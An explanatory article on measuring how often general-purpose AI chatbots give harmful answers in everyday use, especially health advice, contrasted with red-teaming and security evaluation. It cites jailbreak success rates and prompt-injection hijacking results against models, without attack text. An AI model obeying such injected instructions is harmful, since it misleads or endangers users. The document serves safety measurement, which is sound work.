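# Measuring How Often General-Purpose AI Models Harm People in Everyday Use

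## What a rate of harm in everyday use means

Developers train a general-purpose AI model on a very broad range of text and other material, so the same model can draft letters, explain tax rules, write code and answer questions about a rash. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are the best-known services that run on such models. Everyday use is what ordinary people ask of these services for their own purposes, without trying to make them fail. The rate of harm is the share of that use in which the model misleads someone or gives them information that could injure them.

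The rate is hard to measure because people use these models for so many things. The maker of a program that reads mammograms can test it on mammograms, but nobody can list in advance what people will ask ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reported OpenAI data in which practical advice had become the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while coding help had fallen to 4.6%. Such a shift can change the rate of harm even if the model stays the same. For example, harmful answers may become more common if people ask for fewer cover letters and more advice about medication.

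ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by late October, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. (Adding the two would be a mistake. Some people use both, and a service's monthly count normally comes out higher than its weekly one.)

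A large minority of these people ask about their health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT healthcare questions. Its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published in July, gives the newest figure, more than 300 million people a week. Both counts are OpenAI's own, and the company released the second while promoting a health product, but independent surveys also find heavy use. A Pew Research Center survey, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% had done so in the past year. If one in a thousand of OpenAI's 300 million people received a harmful answer in a given week, that would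 be 300,000 people.

### Prevalence and the denominator

Prevalence is the share of answers, conversations or users in which a given harm occurs. The denominator is the total from which that share is calculated, such as all answers or all weekly users. A thousand complaints about bad medical advice could come from a very bad model with a few thousand users or a very good one with a billion, so researchers need the denominator to tell these cases apart.

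The choice of denominator can change the rate enormously. Health questions illustrate this, because Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* project and OpenAI have counted them in several ways. The Rutgers project analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of people in the United States, covering July 2025 to June 2026.

| Denominator | Share involving health | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
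| All ChatGPT messages worldwide | more than 5% | OpenAI |
| Panel conversations, counting only those mainly about health | 10.2% | Rutgers University |
| Panel conversations, counting emotional support as health | 22% | Rutgers University |
| Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide | 1 in 4 | OpenAI |
| People in the panel | 49% | Rutgers University |

Some of the spread comes from different populations and different definitions of a health question, but much of it comes from how the shares are calculated. One health conversation is enough to count someone as a health user, while all their other messages lower the share of messages that are about health. The length of the period matters too. OpenAI's 40 million people a day would add up to 280 million over a week, but a quarter of the 800 million regular users it had at the time is only about 200 million a week, because many of the same people come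 back on other days.

A low rate of harm per answer can lead to a much higher rate per user. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's answers are harmful, and that errors are independent, meaning that one harmful answer makes the next neither more nor less likely. Each answer then has a 0.999 chance of being harmless. The chance that ten answers in a row are all harmless is 0.999 to the power of 10, or about 0.990, so about 1% of ten-answer conversations contain a harmful answer. For a user who receives 200 answers in a month, the chance that all of them are harmless is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 0.82, so about 18% of such users receive at least one harmful answer.

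So 0.1%, 1% and 18% are all correct rates for the same model in the same month. A company could accurately cite the lowest and a critic the highest.

The average user receives fewer than 200 answers a month. Search Engine Journal reported that 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 a week each, which is about 110 a month. At 110 answers, the share of users who receive a harmful one falls to about 10%.

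### Why harmful answers cluster

The calculation above treats errors as independent, but real errors are correlated. Later answers in a conversation build on earlier ones, so a model that misreads a dose in its second answer may repeat the mistake in the next five. People also return to the same subjects across conversations. If a model handles kidney disease badly, someone who has it and often asks about it gets bad answers each time. Errors are correlated across users too, since a gap in the model's knowledge can produce much the same wrong answer for everyone who asks a certain question.

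Suppose 1,000 users each receive 200 answers, and 200 of the 200,000 answers are harmful, a rate of 0.1% per answer. If errors are independent, about 181 users would receive at least one harmful answer. If the harmful answers instead come in runs of five, with each run going to a single person, the rate per answer is the same but at most 40 users, or 4%, would be affected.

Differences in what people ask have a similar effect, and we can roughly estimate its size from OpenAI's January figures. Health makes up about 5% of messages, so if every harmful answer concerned health, an overall rate of 0.1% would mean that 2% of health answers are harmful. If the same quarter of users also asked all the health questions, each of them would receive about 40 health answers among their 200. About 55% of them would get at least one harmful answer, and no other users would. The share of all users who get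 a harmful answer would fall from 18% to 14%, but the risk for people who ask about health would triple.

If 0.1% of answers are harmful, the share of these users who receive a harmful answer could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. It is 20% if no one receives more than one harmful answer, and 0.1% if one user in every thousand receives all of them. Researchers therefore can't calculate the rate per user from the rate per answer alone. They also need to know which answers went to the same person, and that requires records that outsiders rarely have.

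### From a wrong answer to an injured person

Measuring a rate also requires deciding what to count, and public discussion of AI harm tends to conflate four quantities: wrong answers, wrong answers that could hurt someone, people who believed such an answer, and people who were harmed.

Suppose a person on warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, asks a chatbot about ibuprofen. An answer that gives the wrong decade for ibuprofen's invention is wrong but harmless, while one that approves of taking the two drugs together has harm potential, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. An answer that leaves out the interaction can also have harm potential, even if every sentence in it is true. The person may not believe the answer, or may ask a pharmacist or remember a doctor's warning. Even if they believe it, they may never take the ibuprofen, or may take it for two days and be fine.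 Realised harm covers the people whom the answer misled and those who acted on it to their detriment.

Errors can far outnumber the injuries they cause. Suppose 2% of a million health answers, or 20,000, contain an error. If a tenth of those errors could hurt someone, half the people who receive them believe them, and one believer in twenty comes to harm, the result is 2,000 dangerous answers, 1,000 misled people and 50 injured people, or one injury for every 400 errors. These proportions are invented, but researchers in any real study also have to choose between reporting the error rate and reporting the number of people harmed.

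Published figures mostly concern errors. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual issue had fallen by 71% in two months. This figure comes from real conversations, at a scale of billions of messages a week, so it is more relevant to everyday use than a test score. But OpenAI gave no starting rate. The share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9%, or from 0.1% to 0.029%. At a billion answers a week, 29 million flagged answers would remain in the first case and 290,000 in the second. The flags also mark possible errors whether or not anyone believed them.

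There is less evidence about whether users believe what chatbots tell them. In the Pew survey, Kikuchi and colleagues found that only 5% of people who use chatbots for health call the information not too helpful or not at all helpful. This is only weakly reassuring, because people who don't notice an error have no reason to complain about it. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reported a KFF finding that 56% of regular health users feel confident they can tell true from false in what a chatbot gives them, but this measures their confidence, not their skill. The Rutgers University team studied behaviour and found that, in conversations about politics, users asked for evidence 0.22% of the time and brought in an outside source 0.36% of the time. People may check health answers more carefully than political ones, and they may check them elsewhere, which the transcripts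 would not show. Still, the finding gives little reason to assume that users catch most mistakes.

The injured person need not be the user, either. OpenAI estimates that people in the United States send more than 40 million messages a week about healthcare for someone else, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). OpenAI's January document includes the case of a woman in San Francisco who described her mother's sudden loss of vision to ChatGPT, which warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke. The mother, in Indonesia, went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. A study that followed up only with the account holder would not have included the mother.

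OpenAI chose that case because it went well, but it raises a fair objection to any rate of harm reported on its own, which leaves out the people the model helped and what people would have done without it. OpenAI had physicians write answers to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians rated the answers from its GPT-5.5 Instant model more highly. If that result holds up outside the company's own test, some people who receive a bad answer from ChatGPT would have received a worse one elsewhere. A rate of harm is still useful, because a model can do better than the alternatives on average and also injure people in ways its developer could fix.

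### Samples, judges and confidence intervals

Nobody can read billions of answers, so researchers have to estimate every rate from a sample. A representative sample has the same make-up as the full set of answers, and the surest way to get one is to draw answers at random, so that each has a known chance of selection. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately search for inputs that make a model behave badly, produces an unrepresentative sample. Less obvious choices, such as the time of day, can also distort a sample. By OpenAI's count, about seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, so a researcher who sampled only between 8am and 5pm would miss most of them.

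A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Pew surveyed 3,488 people from a standing panel that it builds and weights to represent all US adults. The Rutgers panel has 73,852 members, but they volunteered to share their ChatGPT conversations and may ask different things than other people do. In the Pew survey, 18% of US adults said they use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about, and some of them would probably be less willing than others to share those conversations with a university.

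Someone then has to decide which of the sampled answers are harmful. For health, the natural choice is a doctor. OpenAI works with more than 260 doctors, who had reviewed over 700,000 example responses by June 2026, but that is less than a tenth of one percent of the billions of health messages in a single week. Researchers therefore give much of the labelling to an LLM judge, a language model with written instructions for labelling another model's answers. The Rutgers team used a language model for a simpler job, assigning each conversation to one of 28 subjects. Deciding whether an answer could hurt someone is much harder than deciding whether it concerns health. LLM judges miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones, so careful teams have people label some of the same answers and compare the results.

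A confidence interval is the range of true values that are reasonably consistent with the sample. Pew interviewed 5,119 adults for the poll that ABC News covered and found that 49% had used a chatbot, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, which gives an interval from 47.4% to 50.6%. Intervals are usually calculated so that if Pew ran the same poll many times, about 95% of them would contain the true share. The interval accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for volunteers who differ from other users or a judge that mislabels answers.

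When harms are rare, a random sample can easily miss them. If the true rate is 0.1% and a reviewer reads 1,000 randomly chosen answers, they will find one harmful answer on average, but have a 37% chance of finding none. A reviewer who then reported a rate of zero would be wrong, even if they had judged every answer correctly.

Researchers start by defining the harm in enough detail that two people would label the same answer the same way. They draw a representative sample of conversations, label the answers, and compute a rate with an uncertainty interval. Then they follow up with some of the people involved to learn who believed the answers and who came to harm. A team should decide early how many doctors and statisticians it can afford, because that limits how rare a harm it can measure.

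## How this differs from red-teaming and security evaluation

Average-case measurement means estimating how often a model fails across a representative sample of use. Most published safety testing is of other kinds, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately search for failures, and security evaluation, in which they check whether attackers could misuse or subvert the model, or what dangerous tasks it can do. Both can produce a percentage, which readers can easily mistake for the rate at which ordinary people come to harm.

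Red-teaming began in the military and in cybersecurity. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) draws on 26 interviews to describe how it works for generative AI. Organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to bring out undesirable behaviour, and use the results to fix the model and test later ones. In this field, "adversarial" sometimes refers only to malicious users and sometimes to any stress test, including tests of factual accuracy. So a red team may look for bad medical advice, but it doesn't measure how often patients receive it.

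A person on warfarin might ask a model about ibuprofen. A team doing average-case measurement would sample past conversations at random, so this question would appear in the sample about as often as people ask it. A red team might try dozens of wordings until one got the model to approve the combination. Security evaluators would probably ignore the question, since no attacker is involved.

| | Average-case measurement | Red-teaming | Security evaluation |
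| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How often does the model harm people in everyday use? | Can anyone make the model behave badly, and how? | Could an attacker misuse or subvert the model, and what dangerous tasks can it do? |
| Assumed user | An ordinary person with their own purposes | A tester trying to cause a failure | An attacker with skill, time and money |
| Choice of inputs | Random draw from real conversations | Whatever seems most likely to cause a failure | Attacks and difficult technical tasks |
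| Result | A rate with a margin of error | Examples of failures, or the share of goals the testers achieved | Success or failure at each task |
| Decision | Which common harms to reduce, and whether they are falling | What to fix before release | Whether to release the model, and with which safeguards |

### One failure in 1,000 tries

Suppose a model fails once in every 1,000 tries on average. A tester who makes 1,000 independent tries has about a 63% chance of causing at least one failure (1 − 0.999^1,000), and with 3,000 tries the chance rises to 95%. The everyday failure rate is 0.1% in both cases, so the tester's report of breaking the model and the developer's report that 99.9% of its answers were fine can both be true.

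The everyday rate is hard to infer from the tester's success. A tester with 1,000 tries will succeed at least once 63% of the time if the rate is 0.1%, about 10% of the time if it is 0.01%, and more than 99% of the time at any rate above 0.5%. These figures assume that the tester asks what ordinary people ask. Red-teamers instead pick inputs they expect the model to fail on and adjust after each answer, so they can break a model whose everyday rate is far below 0.1%.

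Researchers often summarise red-teaming as an attack success rate, the share of their goals that testers achieved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this rate depends on the number of tries per goal. It discusses a published comparison that scored one method on a single try at each goal and another on the best of 392 tries. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

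Sampling many answers to the same question can greatly raise the chance of seeing a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. The ranking of the models changed too. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%. A question counts towards the 74% and 64% whether one or 5,000 of its 10,000 answers were harmful, so these figures don't show what share of all answers were harmful.

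Red-teamers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, compared eight ways of judging harm on identical model outputs. The choice of judge and cutoff changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, most studies of jailbreaks (inputs designed to get past a model's safety training) count a model as safe if it refuses harmful requests. The warfarin question can't produce a failure by that standard, because it isn't a harmful request.

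### Test sets made of hard cases

Developers warn readers about this in their own reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, contains some version of the warning in six places. The main one concerns challenging-prompt sets, which are test prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI writes that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic", even though many of the prompts come from production traffic, the real conversations users have with a released model. Similar caveats cover its tests for users under 18, its simulated mental-health conversations, and a set of ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. The same caution applies to outside audits of health advice that used deliberately difficult questions.

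Suppose a developer collects 1,000 conversations in which its old model gave a harmful answer, and the new model gives a harmful answer in 500 of them. The new model's failure rate on this set is 50%, whether the old model failed in one in ten of all its conversations or one in ten million.

Sets of challenging prompts are still useful for comparing models. OpenAI introduced its current one because recent models were scoring close to the maximum on earlier tests, and a test that every model passes can't show which is safer. However, a set built from old models' failures tends to overstate the new model's improvement. OpenAI acknowledges this for its fixed set of jailbreaks. It expected older models to do worse because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat them. A better score on challenging prompts also doesn't reliably show how much the rate of harm in real use has changed. And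 OpenAI runs the main tests on the model alone, without the additional safeguards in the released product.

OpenAI reports how well the model resists jailbreaks by attackers who adapt over several turns, for different numbers of attempts. With n attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all n. The system card also includes results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, on 1,810 attacks that try to hijack a model through material it reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same chance, 8.5% over 15 attempts would be about 0.6% per attempt. This per-attack rate is useful to someone deciding how far to trust the model with untrusted documents, but the everyday rate also depends on how often users encounter an attack.

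Hard cases can understate everyday harm as well as overstate it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A model could therefore pass every test prompt and still fail often on ordinary questions. The test result puts an upper limit on the failure rate for ordinary questions only if there is some reason to think the two rates are linked. Kaur's real queries came from ordinary chat, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers send.

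Kaur also found that the model card for Claude 2, an early model from the developer Anthropic, counted harmful results by prompt instead of by response. Anthropic reported a harmful result on 4 of 328 test prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore calculate the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

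Published reviews have found that most safety tests look little like everyday use. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, catalogued more than 200 evaluations from 2018 to December 2023. Most examined a model's output in isolation, and few studied how people interacted with the model. Multi-turn tests from those years were often red-teaming exercises that assumed a malicious user. Most safety evaluations still score responses to individual harmful prompts, according to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026).

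The largest developers have changed their methods since the early reviews. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and scored every message the model sent. Anthropic now includes multi-turn tests and user wellbeing in its standard evaluations. Testing over several turns can change the result. Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

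Longer conversations make a test more realistic but not representative of everyday use. OpenAI describes the simulated users in its tests as adversarial, and it built those tests around cases that earlier models handled badly. Deployment simulation differs more from red-teaming, because OpenAI replays the opening of real past conversations to a new model and grades the model's next answer. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the method as a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests, which OpenAI continues to run.

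### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, January 2026) compares test sets with real conversations for a single product, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot Ash. The researchers ran four published test sets on Ash and on several of OpenAI's general-purpose models, repeated each prompt 100 times, and had an LLM judge score the answers.

| Test set | What the judge counted | Ash | GPT-5.2 |
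| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 questions about suicide | Direct answers | 11.3% | 60.2% |
| 30 prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate | Harmful answers | 6.2% | 42.7% |
| SimpleSafetyTests, self-harm and eating disorders | Unsafe answers | 0.05% | 0% |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks on self-harm and suicide | Unsafe answers | 0.1% | 0.75% |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers 43% of the time on one test set and never on another, though both covered self-harm and eating disorders. The percentages for direct answers are not really failure rates, because some of the 30 questions were harmless requests for facts, such as how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. The OpenAI models answered the lowest-risk questions directly every time. Ash did so about 5% of the time, which could count as a fault in a different kind of test. Stamatis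 and colleagues still included direct answers in the range they gave for "enabling or harmful content".

The audit covered 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all with users who had agreed to share them. Stamatis and colleagues examined whether the app offered crisis resources, such as a hotline number, when someone showed signs of suicide or self-harm risk. The app's chat model can mention the hotline itself, and a separate classifier that monitors what users write can display a banner.

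An LLM judge read every conversation four times and flagged 800 as possibly involving risk. The classifier had already flagged 456 of them. Clinical psychologists reviewed the rest and found real risk in 80. In 77 of the 80, the chat model had offered crisis resources. The other three involved self-harm but not suicide.

Three missed conversations out of 20,000 is 0.015%. Stamatis and colleagues also gave a rate of 0.38%, which is three out of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. It would be just as reasonable to divide by the 80 conversations in which the risk was real and the classifier had missed it, leaving the chat model as the only safeguard. That gives a rate of 3.75%.

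Ash's failure rate was about 400 times higher on the Center for Countering Digital Hate prompts (6.2%) than in the audit of real conversations (0.015%). Much of that gap arises because every test prompt concerned a risky subject, while the judge flagged only 4% of real conversations. Among flagged conversations, the failure rate was 0.38%, which reduces the gap to about 16 times. The two figures also measure different things. For the test sets, Stamatis and colleagues ran the chat model alone and counted harmful content. For the audit, they assessed the model and classifier together and counted missing crisis resources, so a conversation in which Ash gave bad advice along with a hotline number would have passed.

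The true number of misses may be higher than three, because the psychologists never saw the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag. If one in a thousand of those contained a missed case, the total would be about 22. The rule for sending conversations to review also became stricter between the two batches. All three misses came from September, when a conversation the classifier had missed needed only one flag in four readings to be reviewed. In December it needed three flags. Stamatis and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound.

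Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which has an interest in a low number. They describe the three misses as edge cases, and the details they published partly support this. In one, the only sign of risk was the letters "SH" in the user's last message. In another, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm without giving a hotline number. Calling these edge cases would be more convincing if it came from people outside the company. The rates also can't be applied to a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, because it has different safeguards and people mostly use it for other things.

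The audit found behaviour that the writer of a test set would struggle to invent. One user had a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to it. The classifier missed later messages in this code because they never mentioned self-harm explicitly, but the chat model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

### What random sampling misses

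Some failures are too rare for random sampling to find. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe once in 10 million conversations. A service that handles a billion conversations a week would then produce about 100 a week. OpenAI's doctors had reviewed 700,000 example responses by June 2026, but a random sample of that many conversations would have only about a 7% chance of including at least one catastrophe. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 30 million conversations.

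Unlike the average user, attackers also keep trying, and one success may be all they need. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is an attacker, and each of these 1,200 attackers makes 1,000 independent tries with a 0.1% chance of success. About 760 of them would succeed at least once, receiving about 1,200 harmful answers in total. Spread over 18 billion messages, ChatGPT's weekly total in July 2025, that is one harmful answer in 15 million. A random sample of messages would almost certainly include none of these answers, so the developer's everyday rate would look excellent despite the successful attacks.

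A skilled red team can learn much more from each attempt than a tester can from each prompt on a fixed list. Kaur gives the example of a team that would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, because the team had a 10% chance of failing against a dangerous model and a 90% chance against an acceptable one. A tester with a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a model failure to get the same evidence, if the dangerous model fails on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%.

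The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and real teams seldom know their own figures. To estimate the first figure, a team has to try its methods on a model it already knows to be dangerous. Kaur found that developers often build such models but almost never report the results. If a team would break any model 90% of the time, whether or not it was dangerous, then failing to break one doesn't help the team tell which kind it is. A hundred attempts also count as only one trial if each builds on the last.

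Red-teaming is also better at finding failures that nobody had thought to look for, because average-case measurement requires researchers to define a harm before they can count it. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise attack success rates but defend using red-teaming as an "existence proof" that a bad behaviour is possible. One confirmed example is often enough for a developer to start fixing the problem, whatever the rate.

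Security evaluation can justify expensive decisions without an estimate of everyday use. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, because with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The company responded by strengthening protections against harmful cyber actions, encrypting copies of the model, and monitoring its internal use. It would have needed these measures even if very few ChatGPT users ever asked about hacking.

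In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study done at Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast rare failures from small tests. They estimated the chance that each test prompt would produce a harmful answer, looked at how the highest of these chances grew as they added prompts, and extended the trend to much larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive after release. Jones and colleagues had a language model write their test prompts, so anyone who wanted to forecast rare failures in everyday use would first need a representative sample of real conversations.

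## Deciding what counts as a harmful answer

Even with a random sample of conversations, researchers can't calculate a rate of harm until they decide which answers are harmful. If they only tell graders to look for "subtly wrong" health information, two competent doctors can easily pick out different answers. The researchers have to replace that phrase with questions that different graders will answer the same way.

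In an invented example, a 58-year-old writes that one calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight three days ago, guesses that it is a pulled muscle, and asks how to treat it. The model replies that strains are a common cause of calf pain, recommends rest, ice and gentle stretching, and suggests seeing a doctor if the leg is no better in two weeks. This is reasonable advice for a strain, but swelling in one leg after a long flight can also be a sign of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs and kill. Someone with these symptoms should see a doctor the same day.

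### Kinds of error

A grader who looked only for false statements would pass the calf answer. The table lists six kinds of error and, for each, a version of the answer that contains it.

| Error | How it might appear | What the grader checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False statement | "Clots in the leg don't cause swelling." | Does a current clinical guideline contradict it? |
| Error of omission | The answer covers strains and never mentions a clot. | Is anything missing that a competent doctor would have had to say? |
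| False balance | "Doctors disagree about whether this needs checking." | Does the answer present settled advice as an open dispute? |
| Unjustified certainty | "This is definitely a strain." | Could anyone be this sure from what the user wrote? |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | "You're right, it's a pulled muscle." | Does the answer accept a claim that the facts don't support? |
| Wrong urgency | "It could be a clot, so mention it at your next check-up." | Is the advised timing much later or earlier than guidelines recommend? |

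Graders can check most of these errors against a guideline or the user's own words, so personal taste affects their judgments less than if they were asked whether an answer is misleading. The original calf answer contains at least two of the errors, an omission and under-triage (advising less urgent care than the condition requires). The team should still count it as one harmful answer when computing prevalence.

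Other lists divide errors more finely. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) use 13 types, revising their list after consulting a panel of clinicians. For instance, they separate a wrong dose from a wrong threshold for starting treatment, and they include failing to ask for information the model needs. Their list has no entry for false balance or for agreeing with a user's mistake, so a team that adopted it unchanged could miss both.

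Omissions are the hardest errors to grade consistently, because every answer leaves out most of what could be said. Graders need a list of what a good answer must contain, and whoever writes it should do so before seeing the model's answer. Otherwise, a fluent answer can easily seem complete.

Omissions are also common. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm from what they said and harm from what they left out. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harmful statements and 1.13 for harmful omissions. Anthropic's Claude Opus assigned the scores, but it was also one of the six models and had the lowest omission score, so the ranking deserves some caution.

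### A severity scale

Graders also have to rate how bad an error is. Suppose one doctor rates the calf answer as mildly harmful because most sore calves are caused by strains and this person will probably be fine. Another rates it as severe because a clot can kill. The two may agree about the medicine and disagree only about whether to rate the most likely outcome or the worst one.

The instructions should settle this in advance. One workable rule is to assume the person follows the advice exactly and has the most serious condition a doctor would need to rule out, then rate the worst outcome that could realistically follow. Here is how the rule would apply to four versions of the calf answer.

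| Severity | What could realistically follow | Version of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No effect on health | Tells the person to get the leg checked today, but gets the length of a typical clot wrong |
| Mild | Minor symptoms that soon pass | Tells the person to get it checked today, and to hold ice against bare skin until then |
| Moderate | Harm that needs treatment but isn't life-threatening | Tells the person to get it checked today, and to take somewhat too much ibuprofen until then |
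| Severe | Death, permanent injury or emergency treatment | Recommends two weeks of rest and never mentions a clot |

Both doctors would now rate the original answer as severe. That is a judgement about harm potential, whether or not this person turns out to have a clot. (Misleading answers on other subjects need a different scale, based on how badly they distort someone's beliefs.)

### NOHARM

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) applies a scale of this kind to real clinical questions. Its cases come from a pool of 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. Three physicians sampled consultations from ten common specialties and shortlisted 149 with enough detail and clinical significance. The final test has 100 cases, ten per specialty. The physicians altered details such as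 ages and lab results to protect patients' privacy, and specialists made small corrections or additions to 61% of the cases.

Wu and colleagues had physicians rate possible actions in advance instead of judging each model's answer as a whole. Eight language models proposed 17,278 actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, and the researchers merged similar ones to leave 4,249. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7, 8 or 9 means that leaving the action out could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. A 3, 2 or 1 means that recommending it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm. Actions rated 4 to 6 count as harmless whether recommended or left out.

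An LLM judge then matches the recommendations in a model's answer to the actions the doctors have already rated, so it doesn't have to determine what is dangerous. Wu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 between the judge and doctors, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The doctors' kappa with one another was 0.78.

Wu and colleagues report that 95.5% of the doctors' harm ratings were concordant, but they counted ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action as concordant, even though these run from mild to severe. In 84% of cases the three doctors' ratings were identical or nearly so. The researchers were cautious about the remaining disagreement, counting an error as severe only if all three doctors did and otherwise moving it down a level.

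The fourth version of the paper covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. It gives the overall range. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) names the best and worst general-purpose models.

| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
| --- | --- |
| Best clinical tool | 2.9% |
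| GPT-5.5, the best general-purpose model | 8.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, the worst | about 24.6% |
| Recommending nothing at all | 37% |

Omissions account for more than 80% of the severe errors, but some are less alarming than they first appear. Many concern counselling and follow-up. Wu and colleagues also found that their judge was very strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. General-purpose models scored better overall when the researchers explicitly asked for a complete answer.

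Other errors are plainly dangerous. In one case, a cancer patient had a serious reaction to an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring the patient to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, suggested giving preventive drugs and then going ahead with the infusion at a slower rate.

Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to 101 generalist physicians and scored their answers in the same way. Physicians assigned an AI assistant did better than those using conventional resources, but worse than leading models working alone. This comparison used a combined score for correct and harmful recommendations, so it doesn't give a severe-harm rate for physicians. Physicians may also have lost points for leaving out advice they considered obvious, because the scoring treated omissions strictly.

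Press coverage of an earlier version used a different count. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reported rates from 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 40.1 for GPT-4o mini. One case can contain several errors, so 40 severe errors per 100 cases could mean that 40 cases had one or that only ten cases had any.

### From specialist cases to the public's questions

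Wu and colleagues caution that their harm rates describe only the cases they selected, and don't show how often harm occurs in real care. Klaus and MacCarthy write that GPT-5.5's health responses could cause severe harm almost one time in ten, but Wu's study can't support applying that rate to everyday use. If the rate did apply, and each of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users asked one question, about 27 million people a week would receive an answer that could cause severe harm.

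The cases are questions that doctors sent to specialists and that the researchers then selected for clinical significance. When someone asks ChatGPT how long a cold lasts, the model has far fewer chances to leave out something vital. The test also has as many allergy cases as cardiology cases, regardless of how often the public asks about each.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 8.9% of questions as hard as those in the test and 0.2% of all others. If 1% of the public's health questions are that hard, the overall rate is about 0.3%, and if 20% are, it is about 1.9%. The test score is the same in both cases, so only a sample of real conversations could show which rate is more accurate.

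The rate in everyday use could also be higher than 8.9%. Doctors describe symptoms precisely and include test results, while patients may leave out the detail that matters most. All the models Wu and colleagues tested did worse when the researchers changed details that shouldn't have affected the advice, and ordinary users vary their wording a great deal.

Tests with patients' own questions come closer to everyday use. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), Draelos and colleagues found that 5% to 13% of answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe, depending on the model. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and the rates would apply to everyday use only if the 222 questions resembled what people usually ask.

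### HealthBench

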